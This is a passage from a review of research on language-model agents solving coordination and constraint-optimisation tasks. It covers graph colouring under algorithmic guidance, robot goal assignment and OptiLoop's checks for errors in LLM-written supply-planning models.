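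Rachmut and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 15 networks of 16 agents. They scored each result as ln(1 + e²), where e is the number of errors, such as links between agents of the same colour, or the shortfall from the best solution. For the global form of vertex cover, they added the squares of both. One error gives a score of 0.69 and three errors give 2.30. Gemini did best overall, with these average scores:

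| Guidance | Colouring, local | Matching, local | Cover, local | Colouring, global | Matching, global | Cover, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 1.03 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 1.24 | 2.90 |
| Helper functions in words | 0.55 | 0.78 | 2.21 | 1.92 | 1.11 | 2.35 |
| Helper functions in pseudocode | 0.34 | 0.80 | 3.03 | 1.56 | 1.01 | 3.29 |
| Main procedure in pseudocode | 1.05 | 1.85 | 2.34 | 2.49 | 1.37 | 2.83 |
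| Full pseudocode | 0.76 | 2.61 | 3.48 | 1.89 | 1.85 | 3.68 |

Rachmut and colleagues conclude that partial pseudocode consistently beats no guidance, but their scores for Gemini are less consistent. Pseudocode for the helper functions helped with colouring and matching but not with vertex cover, and only the descriptions in words helped on all six tasks. Many of the differences are small compared with their standard errors, although the gain in local colouring is clear. Llama's results generally improved with every kind of guidance, while Qwen's hardly changed.

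Rachmut and colleagues suggest that partial guidance works because it conveys the idea of an algorithm but lets the model fill in the details. The AgentsNet transcripts suggest a more specific reason. Unguided agents often failed because they had no common strategy, and a shared rule for proposing colours gives them part of one before they send their first message. Full pseudocode also gives them a common strategy, but each agent must then follow a long procedure exactly in every round, which the simulating agents in Mahmud and colleagues' tests had trouble doing. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

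The researchers also tried guidance based on an exhaustive search that undoes choices when they conflict. Full pseudocode reduced the score for the global form of vertex cover from 2.90 to 1.54, but descriptions in words increased it to 4.23. Some Gemini teams beat a program running the exhaustive search, because the program had to stop after the same number of rounds as the teams, long before it could finish.

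The simpler algorithm, run as an ordinary program, solved every local problem. For tasks this well defined, there is little reason to have a language model imitate the algorithm. Guidance would be more useful for tasks with vague or incomplete instructions, but these experiments did not include any.

Agents can also receive guidance while they work. In *Local Work, Global Progress*, Ilin and Richtárik (2026) give each agent one part of a shared solution and tell it how its changes would affect the other parts. Suppose a new route saves a robot 3 steps but causes a collision with a penalty of 10. The agent's own score would improve by 3, but the correction of 10 shows that the team would be worse off by 7. A coordinator checks each proposal against the team's total and merges those that do not interfere with one another.

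In a robot-routing test, three agents with these corrections found collision-free plans in every run, while the same team without them rarely did. Ilin and Richtárik prove that such a team keeps getting closer to the best solution, up to a limit set by errors in the corrections. The proof requires that whenever the solution can be improved, some agent can improve it alone. This condition fails when, for example, two agents must both move a shared meeting at the same time.

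### Choosing goals without negotiation

The agents in these tests exchanged messages for many rounds. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) studied how well agents could coordinate with almost no communication. Two to six robots on a 20 × 20 grid must each reach a different goal, and the team tries to minimise the time until the last robot arrives. Every robot knows the whole map. Each robot's language model ranks the goals, and the robots exchange these rankings once.

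If two robots choose the same goal, each independently names the robot that should have it. In the study's example, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. A fixed rule that favours the robot with the lower number gives G to robot 1, so robot 2 reaches H after 8 steps. If both robots name robot 2, robot 1 goes to H and the team finishes after 5 steps. If the robots disagree, they wait one step and try again, and if they still disagree, a random draw decides.

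This method builds on *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models* (Ismayilov, Meriaux and colleagues, 2025), which used the fixed rule. Sinishaw and colleagues compared the two approaches with the same initial rankings, running seven models five times on each of 100 maps. The runs with independent decisions produced 8,511 conflicts, 82% of which involved two robots.

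| Model | Agreed at first attempt | Average finish, fixed rule | Average finish, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

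The best possible assignments averaged 13.17 steps, and a greedy method that sends robots to their nearest goals averaged 16.11. These averages leave out runs that had not finished after 100 steps. There were 37 such runs with the fixed rule and 9 when the models decided.

Good initial rankings mattered as much as agreement. Qwen's robots agreed on 95.9% of conflicts, but they had more than twice as many conflicts as the Gemma robots and finished later. With Gemma 4 E4B, the rankings and the fixed rule alone closed 59% of the gap between the greedy method and the best possible result, and the models' decisions raised this to 81%.

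The agreement rates are less surprising given that each prompt contained the distances and the team's payoff for every unanimous choice, so a robot could name the winner with the highest payoff. An ordinary program with a fixed rule for ties could do the same, and identical copies of it would always agree. The study did not compare the models with such a program. It shows that some small language models can read a shared payoff table reliably, but they may have no advantage over a simple program on this task.

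### Constraints that a model gets wrong

Those robots received correct payoffs, but if a language model has to write the constraints itself, the program may run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. *OptiLoop* (Xu, Wang and Dinh, 2026) studies this in supply planning, where a retailer and a vendor must agree on orders. Each side has a private optimisation model, and a coordinator adjusts prices until their plans match. A language model writes the vendor's model from a description and a list of data. This is not a DCOP, but it also requires turning text into variables, constraints and costs.

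Xu and colleagues describe several kinds of error:

| Error | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Wrong response to prices | For example, a cost has the wrong sign |
| Misplaced cost | A cost multiplies a fixed number instead of a decision |
| Missing cost | The program never uses a cost that is in the data |
| Wrong scope | A limit covers the wrong items, or the model omits it |
| Empty plan | The model orders little or nothing because of a bad limit or objective |
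| Wrong format | The output has the wrong shape or lacks a required part |

Checking that the program runs can catch a wrong format but may miss the other errors. OptiLoop therefore also runs the vendor's model with a trusted retailer's model in a short trial. If the vendor's plan responds strangely, a language model corrects the code or rewrites the whole formulation.

In one test, a warehouse received 25 units of each product every week, and the description gave a cost for making the products. The language model added a separate decision about how much to produce to the vendor's model, so the vendor could set production to zero, ship the units that arrived anyway and avoid the production cost. The code had no obvious error. When the target order was raised from 30 units to 80 in a trial, the vendor's result in the model improved, although larger orders should have cost it more. This led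 to a corrected model that charged the production cost for every unit shipped.

On 40 test problems, each run five times, the methods gave these results:

| Method | Vendor's objective correct | Joint plan within 0.1% of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Write the model once | 45% | 48% |
| Check that it runs | 66% | 68.5% |
| Add a trial and repairs | 80% | 80% |
| Add lessons from earlier problems | 93% | 89% |

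Trials and code checks together fixed 8 of the 13 problems that were still wrong after the basic checks. The language model was Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, so newer models may make fewer errors. Some of the remaining failures came from descriptions with more than one reasonable meaning, and although a trial can expose strange behaviour, it cannot show which meaning the writer intended.

### Uncertain instructions and uncertain events

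The same kind of error could affect the three rescuers. Suppose the instructions mention that rescuer 3 has no boat, but the language model leaves out that constraint. The solver will send rescuer 3 to the flood and report a total of 14. An exact algorithm would guarantee that this assignment is the best, but only for the problem it received. People make such mistakes too. Nair and Tambe's helicopter COP required a scout to set off, although the mission plan required one to arrive.

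Uncertainty about the specification is uncertainty about which problem the team should solve. The team may be able to remove it before starting work by asking the person who wrote the instructions. Asking will not reveal whether a bridge will collapse (transition uncertainty) or whether a rescuer will notice the collapse (observation uncertainty). Accurate probabilities for the bridge will not help if the model omits rescuer 3's need for a boat. Mahmud and colleagues allow agents to question people about unclear instructions, but their experiments did not test this.

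Most of these studies leave out the other two kinds of uncertainty. Mahmud and colleagues used fixed costs, and Xu and colleagues provided demand and costs as known data. In Sinishaw and colleagues' grid, every robot sees the whole map and every move succeeds. Agents in AgentsNet and in Rachmut and colleagues' tests start out knowing only their own neighbours, but the network never changes and every message arrives. Ilin and Richtárik's coordinator can calculate the exact value of any proposal.

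The 2025 framework by Nakamura and colleagues is a partial exception. It draws a situation c at random and gives each agent i only a private observation oᵢ(c). The agents look for policies πᵢ that maximise the average reward

E[F(π₁(o₁(c)), …, πₙ(oₙ(c)); c)]

An agent may therefore lack information that its teammates have, which is a limited form of observation uncertainty. The definition covers only one decision per variable, so no agent has to notice a failure and respond to it later.

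*MACRO-LLM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deals with partial observation more directly. Its language-model agents see only their own surroundings and plan only a limited time ahead, so they must reason about what their neighbours will do next. They do this without constraint optimisation.
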